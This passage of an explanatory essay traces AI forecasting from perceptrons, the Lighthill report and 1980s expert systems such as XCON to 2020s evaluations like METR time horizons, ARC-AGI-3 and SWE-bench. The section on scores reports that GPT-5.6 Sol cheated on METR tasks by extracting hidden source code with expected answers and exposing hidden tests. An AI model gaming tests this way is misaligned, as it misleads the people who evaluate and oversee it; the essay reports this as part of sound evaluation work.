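> - both inputs 1, output off: a + b ≤ t

The middle two lines imply that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is greater than t, which contradicts the last line.

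Rosenblatt's full design placed a layer of fixed detectors between the picture and the weights, and a detector that sees both inputs removes this contradiction. But Minsky and Papert showed that to tell whether the number of black dots is odd, at least one detector has to see every dot at once, however large the picture is. This proved that a particular method would not scale, which was much stronger evidence than a run of disappointing demonstrations. The proof covered networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert suspected that extra layers would not help, but did not prove it. Funding for neural networks nevertheless shrank to almost nothing.

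The fourth critic, Lighthill, was an outsider who spent two months reading the literature and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) named combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the disappointments. It found that problem-solving programs worked "when and only when" their programmers had built in a substantial amount of human knowledge about the particular problem. After 25 years, chess programs played like experienced amateurs, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had written the scoring formula.

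Lighthill treated SHRDLU as the best case for the optimists, since it had revived hopes across the field. SHRDLU needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about blocks on a table. Lighthill expected combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the same methods to a much wider subject. He also compared AI with ordinary engineering, which had already produced an aircraft landing system with a failure rate below one in ten million.

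### The replies to Lighthill

The Science Research Council printed several responses alongside Lighthill's survey. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, thought it irrelevant that progress had fallen short of the wilder forecasts, because reviewers should judge a science by what it has found out. He wrote that everyone in the field already knew blind search was hopeless, and that the purpose of the research was to find better methods. He also wrote that "one simply cannot know at this stage" whether heuristics could cope with very large bodies of knowledge.

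Sutherland defended robots by arguing that researchers had not realised how messy real images are until they connected cameras to their programs. His argument partly supports the critics, because people who type in a tidy description of a scene have already done much of the work of seeing it.

Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their views. He also compared robots and chess programs to wind tunnels, which engineers use to test theories cheaply before they build aircraft. But wind-tunnel results are useful because engineers have worked out rules for scaling them up from a small model to a full-sized plane. AI had no such rules, and Michie himself admitted that its theory was primitive.

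McCarthy thought the landing system was an unfair comparison because it relied on radio signals and a clear runway, whereas finding and landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI. He also admitted that researchers too often got a computer to do something for the first time and published the fact without explaining how the program worked or what class of problems it could handle.

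These were good arguments for continuing the research but a much weaker defence of the forecasts, because none of the respondents could point to a general program that kept working as the problems it was given got larger.

### A scaling checklist

Four questions follow from these disputes, and an outsider could have asked all of them in the 1960s.

| Question | What to measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
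|---|---|---|---|
| Does performance hold up on larger problems? | Success rate, time and cost at several sizes | Cost multiplies with each extra step | The next method may scale differently |
| How much does each new task need from people? | Hours of expert work to add a task | The second task costs as much as the first | A hand-built program can still be useful |
| Does it work on inputs its builders did not choose? | Results on material that outsiders pick | Only the builders' own examples succeed | Outsiders may pick unusually hard cases |
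| Do customers outside government research funding pay for it? | Repeat purchases in competition with ordinary methods | Research grants are the only income | Useful research can be years from a product |

The first measurement requires several problem sizes because it must show how fast the running time grows. If a program takes four times as long for each extra step, going from eight steps to twenty multiplies the time by 4^12, or about 17 million. Someone who timed it at five, six, seven and eight steps could have discovered this growth rate in an afternoon.

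The third question best separates systems that will scale from those that won't. Both kinds are about equally likely to succeed on their builders' own sentences, so the likelihood ratio of such a demonstration is near 1. Success on a stranger's text is better evidence, because a fragile system is much less likely to achieve it.

Hand-tailoring casts more doubt on the AGI claim than on the technology claim. DENDRAL, a program that worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements, had detailed knowledge of chemistry built into it, and even Lighthill called it successful. It was evidence that computers could do skilled work in one field, but extending it to another would have required collecting a new body of expertise. Even so, companies paid for many such programs in the 1980s.

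### Wrong dates or wrong methods?

Several of the old ideas did succeed once researchers had far more computing power. The warning signs of the 1960s can therefore also be read as evidence that researchers had basically the right methods but expected them to succeed too soon.

Chess is the clearest case. McCarthy bet £250 that programs would play much better by 1978, and lost. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that people had largely designed. This was the approach Lighthill had described, on a much larger scale. Learning by self-play, as in Samuel's checkers program, also succeeded later, when DeepMind combined it with neural networks and search to beat the best human players at Go.

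The same cases also count against the early forecasts. Many researchers in the 1950s believed a program that played great chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. Deep Blue reached that milestone but could only play chess, so it lacked the general intelligence that great chess was supposed to indicate.

Neural networks needed new ideas as well as faster machines. In the 1980s researchers showed how to train networks with several layers, which don't have the limits that Minsky and Papert had proved for simple perceptrons. Later networks were also trained on far more examples. Shannon had anticipated part of this in 1961, when he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function.

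Other methods had to be replaced rather than developed further. Researchers did not build today's translation systems by adding more rules to the Georgetown program, or today's chatbots by enlarging SHRDLU's simulated world of blocks. McCarthy gave much the same verdict on the General Problem Solver in his reply to Lighthill. Its inventors had made predictions with specific dates because they believed that any problem would fit their scheme, and he thought they were mistaken about the scheme.

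The critics made the opposite error when they concluded that no method would scale because existing ones did not. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs ordinary knowledge about the world, but wrong that no machine could have it. Large language models pick up much of that knowledge from text, without anyone writing an encyclopaedia for them, and they easily handle his example of the box and the pen. Lighthill wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", yet banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques by the 1990s. He was more careful when he reported a general view among students of the field that no highly general system able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did.

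The checklist would therefore have given one serious false alarm. A funder who used it in 1969 would have rejected neural networks along with the rest, even though their descendants now dominate the field. The checklist's results apply only to the method and scale tested, so someone has to repeat the measurements when either changes.

The difference between a wrong date and a wrong method may not matter much to an investor. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a $100 payoff is worth about $51 today if it arrives in ten years, as Simon expected for chess, but under $7 if it takes forty. An investor who paid $51 would have overpaid by about $44, even though the prediction eventually came true.

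## Do systems hold up in daily use? Expert systems in the 1980s

XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check customers' orders, would have done well on most of the checklist that the programs of the 1960s failed. It worked on orders that its builders had not chosen, and a profit-making company paid for it. Many other companies also bought expert systems, but several of the suppliers closed in 1987 and 1988, and most of the early systems were out of use by 1992. The suppliers' revenue had shown that customers wanted to try the technology, but not how much they would have to spend to keep it working.

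### How the rules worked

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the program and called it R1. DEC used the name XCON. It took an order for a VAX-11/780, a computer that DEC sold in a very large number of variations, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams to show technicians where everything went. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, translates some of the rules into English. In simplified form, one of them is:

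> IF the current task is assigning power supplies
> AND a circuit module already has a place in a cabinet
> AND the cabinet has space for that module's power supply
> AND an unused power supply is available
> THEN put the power supply in that space

The program keeps a list of facts about the order and compares them with the conditions of its rules. It picks one rule whose conditions are all true and carries out that rule's action. This changes the facts, so different rules may now apply, and the cycle repeats until the order is complete. Twenty sample orders averaged 88 components, and R1 needed about 1,056 cycles and two and a half minutes of computer time per order.

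When several rules apply at once, the program uses the one that matches the most facts. For example, one kind of module needs a particular voltage regulator as well as a power supply. Both the general rule above and a special rule for this module apply, but the program uses the special rule because it matches more of the facts.

R1 rarely had to search, because at nearly every step its rules held enough knowledge to pick an acceptable next move. It therefore avoided the combinatorial explosion that earlier programs could not handle. The main exception was fitting circuit boards into limited space, where it sometimes had to try several arrangements. Adding rules barely increased the time per cycle, so most of the burden of expanding the system fell on the people who wrote the rules.

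### Getting the knowledge out of specialists

Much of the knowledge R1 needed was not written down. McDermott started in December 1978 with two manuals and five or six days of tutoring from DEC's specialists. For each part of the job, he asked them what they would normally do, then pressed them for exceptions. After four months, his program had fewer than 200 rules about configuration and could handle only the simplest orders.

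McDermott thought he had most of the relevant knowledge by then. When the specialists checked the program's output for harder orders, they found mistakes caused by conditions nobody had mentioned, though most of these seemed obvious once explained. The specialists could recognise exceptions but could not list them on request. He spent the next four months showing them faulty output and asking what they would have done instead, and how they would have known to do it. He then usually copied the faulty rule and added a condition to the copy, and the number of configuration rules almost tripled.

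This method also explains why expert systems failed outside their rules, a weakness known as brittleness. If McDermott had never heard about the special regulator, R1 would have applied the general rule and installed the power supply without the regulator, with no sign in the output that the result was doubtful. R1 contained no knowledge of electricity that could have exposed the mistake, because its task names were symbols with no description attached.

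### XCON's first seven years

DEC tested R1 in October and November 1979. Six specialists spent one to two hours checking each of 50 orders and found 12 errors in R1's knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, R1 configured all 50 orders correctly. It then processed more than 300 further orders, and all but nine of the results were acceptable. R1 had 772 rules by April 1980, and McDermott reported that extending its knowledge was "quite easy".

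A university lecture note, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, gives 1986 figures of 80,000 orders processed, 95% to 98% accuracy, and estimated savings of $25 million a year. The savings estimate depends on a guess about what DEC would have spent without the program. The accuracy was about the same as in 1980, though the two tests may have counted errors differently. DEC's later work on the rules seems mostly to have extended the program to more products at the same standard.

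Maintaining XCON took a lot of work. Soloway and colleagues (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that the system had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or about a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it to make maintenance easier.

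Upkeep grew partly because there were more rules to revise. If half the rules change each year, a rule base eight times as large needs eight times as many revisions. Each revision can also disturb other rules. Among n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, which is about 298,000 for 772 rules and 19.2 million for 6,200, or 65 times as many. McDermott had limited this problem by dividing the rules among small subtasks of about eight rules each, so that most side effects stayed within one subtask. The burden therefore probably grew by much less than 65 times. But Soloway and colleagues described the system as increasingly difficult to change, which suggests that each revision did come to require more work.

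DEC evidently still thought the work worthwhile. Its manufacturing organisation had used the program regularly since January 1980, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years*. Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989) describes a group of configuration systems that the company had built over the previous decade.

### What suppliers sold

Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a trade newsletter, estimated the income of US companies that sold tools for building expert systems. The figures are in millions of dollars and leave out hardware.

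| Type of product | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized tools | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Mainframe tools | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| Tools written in the language Lisp | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Tools for one type of problem | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Consulting, assumed to be 30% of product income | 20.3 | 24.2 | 32.6 |
| Total | 87.8 | 104.7 | 141.1 |

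The newsletter printed the last total as 131.1, an addition error. Its text also gives mid-sized sales in 1989 as about $30 million instead of $23.5 million, which would raise that year's total to about $113 million. The editors trusted only the overall picture. Estimates from the research firm Ovum were about twice as high.

By the table's figures, sales grew by 19% in 1989, fast enough to double in about four years but far more slowly than investors had hoped. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, found that the market was an order of magnitude smaller than the $4 billion in a widely quoted forecast. Sales in 1989 also fell short of the newsletter's own forecasts, with suppliers selling about 4,500 mid-sized tools rather than 7,000, and 237 mainframe tools rather than 400.

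Many of the sales were also poor evidence of daily use. The most popular small tool, VP-Expert, had sold about 60,000 copies, many of them to schools. Cutter Information Corp. thought that schools and people who wanted to experiment bought most of the small tools sold. It estimated that several thousand small and medium expert systems, and several hundred larger ones, were in use in the United States. Even if all of them had been built with VP-Expert, most copies would never have led to a working system.

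Lisp machines show how badly equipment sales can mislead. Lisp was the main programming language of American AI research, and ordinary computers of the early 1980s ran it slowly. Symbolics, which former members of MIT's AI laboratory founded in 1980, sold expensive workstations built to run it fast. Its business depended on customers continuing to write expert systems in Lisp and on ordinary computers staying too slow for it. Neither condition lasted more than a few years. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun became fast enough, and corporate buyers wanted expert systems that ran on their existing mainframes, where many employees could use them at once.

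The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that Lisp workstations still made up 20% of the hardware in use for expert systems in 1989, but that customers had bought most of them earlier. By then Symbolics was turning from hardware to software, and it went bankrupt in 1993. But sales of mainframe tools doubled in 1989, so the fate of the Lisp machine makers is weak evidence of whether customers still wanted expert systems.

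The same newsletter announced that "the AI winter is over" and that the surviving suppliers were about to prosper. It also predicted that people would soon stop using the term "expert systems", partly because few of the systems had ever done an expert's job.

### Two government programmes

Governments also paid for much of the boom. Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and aimed to build computers that would use many processors in parallel to reason by logic, and that people could eventually talk to in ordinary language. Over about ten years it cost more than ¥50 billion, or roughly $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. The researchers built working parallel machines and trained many engineers, but the machines could not compete commercially with ordinary computers, which had improved quickly. The project did not come close to its more ambitious goals for language and reasoning.

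DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. It planned a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The test vehicle could follow a road slowly, but it was far from ready to scout a battlefield. The programme also paid for chips, parallel computers and other technology, so only part of the $1 billion went to AI. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, new AI spending under the programme was cancelled in 1988.

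Neither budget is evidence of commercial demand. Officials spent the money partly to avoid falling behind another country, and American fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA justify its own.

### The panel of 1984

Some researchers saw trouble coming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which discussed whether expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott of Yale, who is not the McDermott who built XCON, opened with a worst case for the next five years, in which Strategic Computing would collapse, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every start-up would fail and funding would disappear. He called this an "AI Winter", a name some people were already using.

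Drew McDermott said that neither this scenario nor a milder version of it was very likely, though people often remember the panel as a prediction of the winter. Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He had noticed that large companies were starting AI groups with people who had little training in the field. He expected that when these groups disappointed their managers, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Department of Defense.

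Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly forecast a shake-out among the makers of AI machines and expert systems. He also expected government funding to continue and probably grow, but four years later DARPA stopped new AI spending under its main programme. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. He thought they would become better informed and keep paying as long as a reasonable share of projects succeeded.

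An audience member then asked for examples of successful expert systems from the previous five years other than R1. John McDermott named several, including the Drilling Advisor and some newer systems at DEC. He had heard that users valued the systems outside DEC, but he did not know how much money those systems saved or how regularly people used them. This was a worrying answer for an industry with so many new companies. Collections of success stories, such as Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii's *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), which covers IBM and Toyota among others, don't settle the matter either, because even a passing fashion can produce enough good cases to fill a book.

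### How many systems lasted

Gill's study provides better evidence because he started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications and followed the systems forward. He traced an important subset of them by telephone and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of the systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If the yearly rate of loss was constant, a system had about an 80% chance of surviving each year (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

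This is a disappointing record for systems that someone thought worth cataloguing. Systems that never reached regular use were less likely to be listed, so the survival rate for all projects was probably lower. But companies also retire ordinary software, and without a comparison group it is hard to say how much worse expert systems did.

Gill found that most of the short-lived systems had not missed their technical or economic objectives. They fell out of use mainly because users did not accept them, the company could not keep their developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. This counts against the simple explanation that expert systems collapsed because they did not work or save money. It partly supports the idea that maintenance was the weak point. A program that depends on the two people who wrote its rules is expensive to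 maintain, even if the expense doesn't appear in a budget until one of them leaves. But a change of priorities can end a system that is cheap to maintain, so maintenance cannot explain every loss.

### The maintenance-cost test

The history of XCON suggests that one test of any system in daily use is whether the cost of extending and maintaining it falls or rises as it covers more work. The test has to use the cost per unit of work, such as per order handled, because the total nearly always rises.

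An example with invented figures shows why revenue can miss the problem. Suppose every rule in a system is worth $4,000 a year to its owner, and half the rules need revision each year. Each revision costs $1,000, plus $1 for every rule in the system, because an engineer has to check for side effects. With n rules, the yearly benefit after upkeep is:

> 4,000n − 0.5n × (1,000 + n) = 3,500n − 0.5n²

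| Rules | Yearly benefit before upkeep | Yearly upkeep | Upkeep per rule | Benefit after upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4.0 million | $1.0 million | $1,000 | $3.0 million |
| 3,500 | $14.0 million | $7.9 million | $2,250 | $6.1 million |
| 6,200 | $24.8 million | $22.3 million | $3,600 | $2.5 million |
| 7,000 | $28.0 million | $28.0 million | $4,000 | nothing |

The benefit before upkeep grows all the way to 7,000 rules, but the owner should have stopped at 3,500. If consultants are hired to maintain the system, their revenue grows fastest when the system is becoming a bad bargain. An analyst who looked only at sales would think the industry was healthy until customers began to cancel. Upkeep per rule is a much earlier warning sign, since it more than doubles between the first two rows.

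The two most useful measurements are the hours of skilled work needed to add one more product or task, and the yearly hours of upkeep per thousand cases handled. An analyst needs both at two or more system sizes. McDermott's remark that R1 was easy to extend was probably true when it had 772 rules, but it didn't show whether this would still be true at 6,200. Upkeep also depends on the subject, because rules about something that seldom changes need few revisions. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared the unrealistic expectations of the time with actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

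The test applies equally to systems that learn from data. They remove the large cost of writing a rule for every exception, but the calculation should still include the hours people spend checking the results, connecting the system to other software and repairing it when the business changes. A rising cost is not necessarily permanent, because a better design can lower it, as DEC hoped RIME would.

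### Rules inside ordinary software

Rule-based programming continued after its suppliers collapsed. *AI memories*, a post on the blog Software Memories, attributes the industry's failure partly to the difficulty of debugging and maintaining collections of rules. It also recalls some successful projects and notes that the core technology survives as what programmers now call a "rules engine". A rules engine, which few of its users would call AI, applies a company's stated rules to each case, for instance to decide whether an applicant qualifies for a loan.

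Product configuration survived as well. In *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues trace it from rule-based programs such as XCON through model-based ones to mainstream business software. A model-based configurator keeps the description of each product separate from the general method for combining parts. Developers can then add a product mostly by describing it, without rewriting rules that mention other products, which addresses the maintenance work that had troubled DEC.

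The expert systems that survived did not bring the transformation that promoters had promised. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a later survey of UK organisations, found very little use of expert systems, and often only in routine roles. Rules seem to have lasted best where people had already written them down, as prices, regulations or product specifications. A programmer can copy a change from a document more easily than get it from a specialist, who may not remember an exception until the program gets it wrong.

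## Testing what AI of the 2020s can do

The scaling checklist drawn from the 1960s has four questions. Test results can help answer three of them: how well a system performs on larger problems, how much human work each new task requires, and whether the system succeeds on inputs its builders did not choose. The fourth is whether customers other than government research funders pay for the technology. They do pay for today's AI, but they also paid for expert systems in the 1980s, so having paying customers distinguishes the current boom from the 1960s but not from the 1980s.

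### How METR measures task length

The best-known test of performance on larger problems comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. METR plots each system's time horizon on a chart. Investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading, and AI companies compete for the top position on it, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

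METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the examples of training a simple classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model, which takes about four hours.

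Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

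The horizon does not measure how long an AI system spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault.

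### From minutes to hours

The first five rows of this table come from METR's January 2026 update, the sixth from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last from The Decoder. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current figures for some of the earlier models are a little lower.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
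| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to use |

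The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting date. METR's January figures are 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days from 2023 onwards (about 7-fold) and 89 days from 2024 onwards (about 17-fold). The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks, and with METR's earlier, smaller set it was 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024.

The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every four and a half months. The doubling time is 5.4 months if the true value for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval, and 3.5 months if it is at the top. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether progress sped up in early 2026, but the uncertainty is much too small to cast doubt on the growth itself. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the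 year. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

Readings above 16 hours are unreliable because METR is running out of hard tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a system can do and tasks it can't to estimate its ability. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the result on one or two of them can move the estimate by many hours. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and estimated the rest.

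METR has since added harder tests. In September 2026, it tried Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). A larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

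Today's AI systems, like those of the 1960s, fail more often as tasks get longer. But faster computers barely helped the early search programs handle longer tasks, while the length of task that language models can handle has grown about 200-fold in three years. Developers also spent far more on the later models, so a full comparison has to include cost.

### Breadth, and what people still supply

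METR's main tasks are nearly all about software. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader and combines the results of many benchmarks. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer almost everything correctly, and the index gets round this by linking easy tests to hard ones. It assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch AI then looks for the values that best fit the scores:

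> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

In a made-up example, two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150 and the same slope, 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 would score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. A model at 160 would score 95% and 73%. The easier benchmark hardly separates strong models any more, but results from models tested on both determine the gap between the two difficulties. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a capability of 150 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one at 75.

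The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts growth after April 2024 at about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by just under 16 points a year. On this measure, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

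In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months, which is close to METR's own recent estimates. One company can depart from the trend. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a METR report quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, which does not raise the world's best score.

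Current systems differ most from the old ones in how much human work each task requires. DENDRAL worked only on chemistry, and DEC's engineers had to rewrite about half of XCON's rules every year. A single language model can attempt tests in law, mathematics and programming without a specialist writing rules for any of them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the time horizons were very different.

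Developers now do some of the hand-tailoring during training. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and is rewarded when it succeeds. This has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. For such tasks, people have to create the exercises and a way to grade them, one subject at a time, which is a little like collecting rules from specialists. But training in one subject can also improve a model in others, whereas a rule about power supplies was useful only for computer cabinets.

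### Problems the builders did not choose

In 1954 the Georgetown researchers selected the sentences for their own demonstration. Outsiders now set many of the tests. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

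The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. The foundation got the lower score with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and the higher one with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed. The lower score is the right one to compare with 0.5%, while the higher one shows how much a system can gain when its builders also design features the harness uses.

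Even the like-for-like rise of 62 points in six months is hard to interpret, because it probably reflects both better general reasoning and preparation for this type of problem. Developers had not seen the games used for scoring, but they knew from March what kind to expect and could practise on similar ones.

FrontierMath Tier 4 tests research-level mathematics. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the new version and later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrections changed the test, but not nearly enough to explain the rise from 5% to 98%. The result calls for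 caution mainly because OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems.

Unsolved problems are a stricter test because their answers can't be in the training data. In late November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians would still need to confirm that the Lean statement matches the hypothesis. If the proof stands, it goes far beyond anything the programs of the 1960s achieved on problems set by outsiders. It would still be a success that the developer chose to announce, and such announcements leave out the problems a model failed to solve.

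### Scores that are too high or too low

In SWE-bench Verified, for several years the standard test of AI programming, a model tries to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether each repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

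The audit found faulty tests in about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that wrote a correct repair every time could score as little as 84%. It also found contamination: leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so two models with equal scores can differ considerably in skill. Above about 84%, a higher score may reflect a better memory of the published solutions.

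Cheating is another problem in testing AI. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

The Decoder reports that Sol's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures to more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. That range spans about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. METR considered none of these estimates reliable, though it did not believe that Sol was far ahead of other leading models.

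A very low score on a new benchmark can mislead too. In November 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis introduced a test of valuable professional work, including chip design, law and finance, on which the best model scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Designers of a new benchmark choose problems that current models mostly fail, since the benchmark would be useless otherwise. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started much lower than 12%, and it had lost most of its difficulty within six months.

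### The sceptics' case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised METR's chart since it first appeared. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, he objects that success half the time is a low standard, because reliability is the main weakness of generative AI. He adds that the chart covers only software, and that Mythos was not far off trend on the ECI.

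The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. GPT-5's horizon on METR's earlier tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Putting both figures into the logistic formula gives a b of about 0.8, which implies a horizon of under four minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%. These last two figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. For Mythos Preview, Naam gives a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80%.

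METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If so, a stricter standard delays each milestone without changing the trend. On GPT-5's curve, the 80% horizon is two and a half doublings behind the 50% horizon, or ten months at one doubling every four months. The 99% horizon is eight doublings behind, or nearly three years. But Marcus is right that nobody has the data to confirm that the 99% horizon is growing at the same rate.

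Running a system several times and keeping the successful attempt would help less than the 50% figure suggests. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Other critics object to how METR uses the time people take to complete tasks. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the quality of the tasks but rejects measuring their difficulty by how long experts take. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed a small and biased sample of its staff's peers. Errors in the human times would affect the length of the horizons more than their trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would halve all the horizons but leave the doubling time the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between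 short and long tasks, and METR has timed few people on the long ones.

Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges. A computer scores them all, none involves working with other people or agents, and few include a penalty for mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives evidence from real work, though the company measured its own products. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

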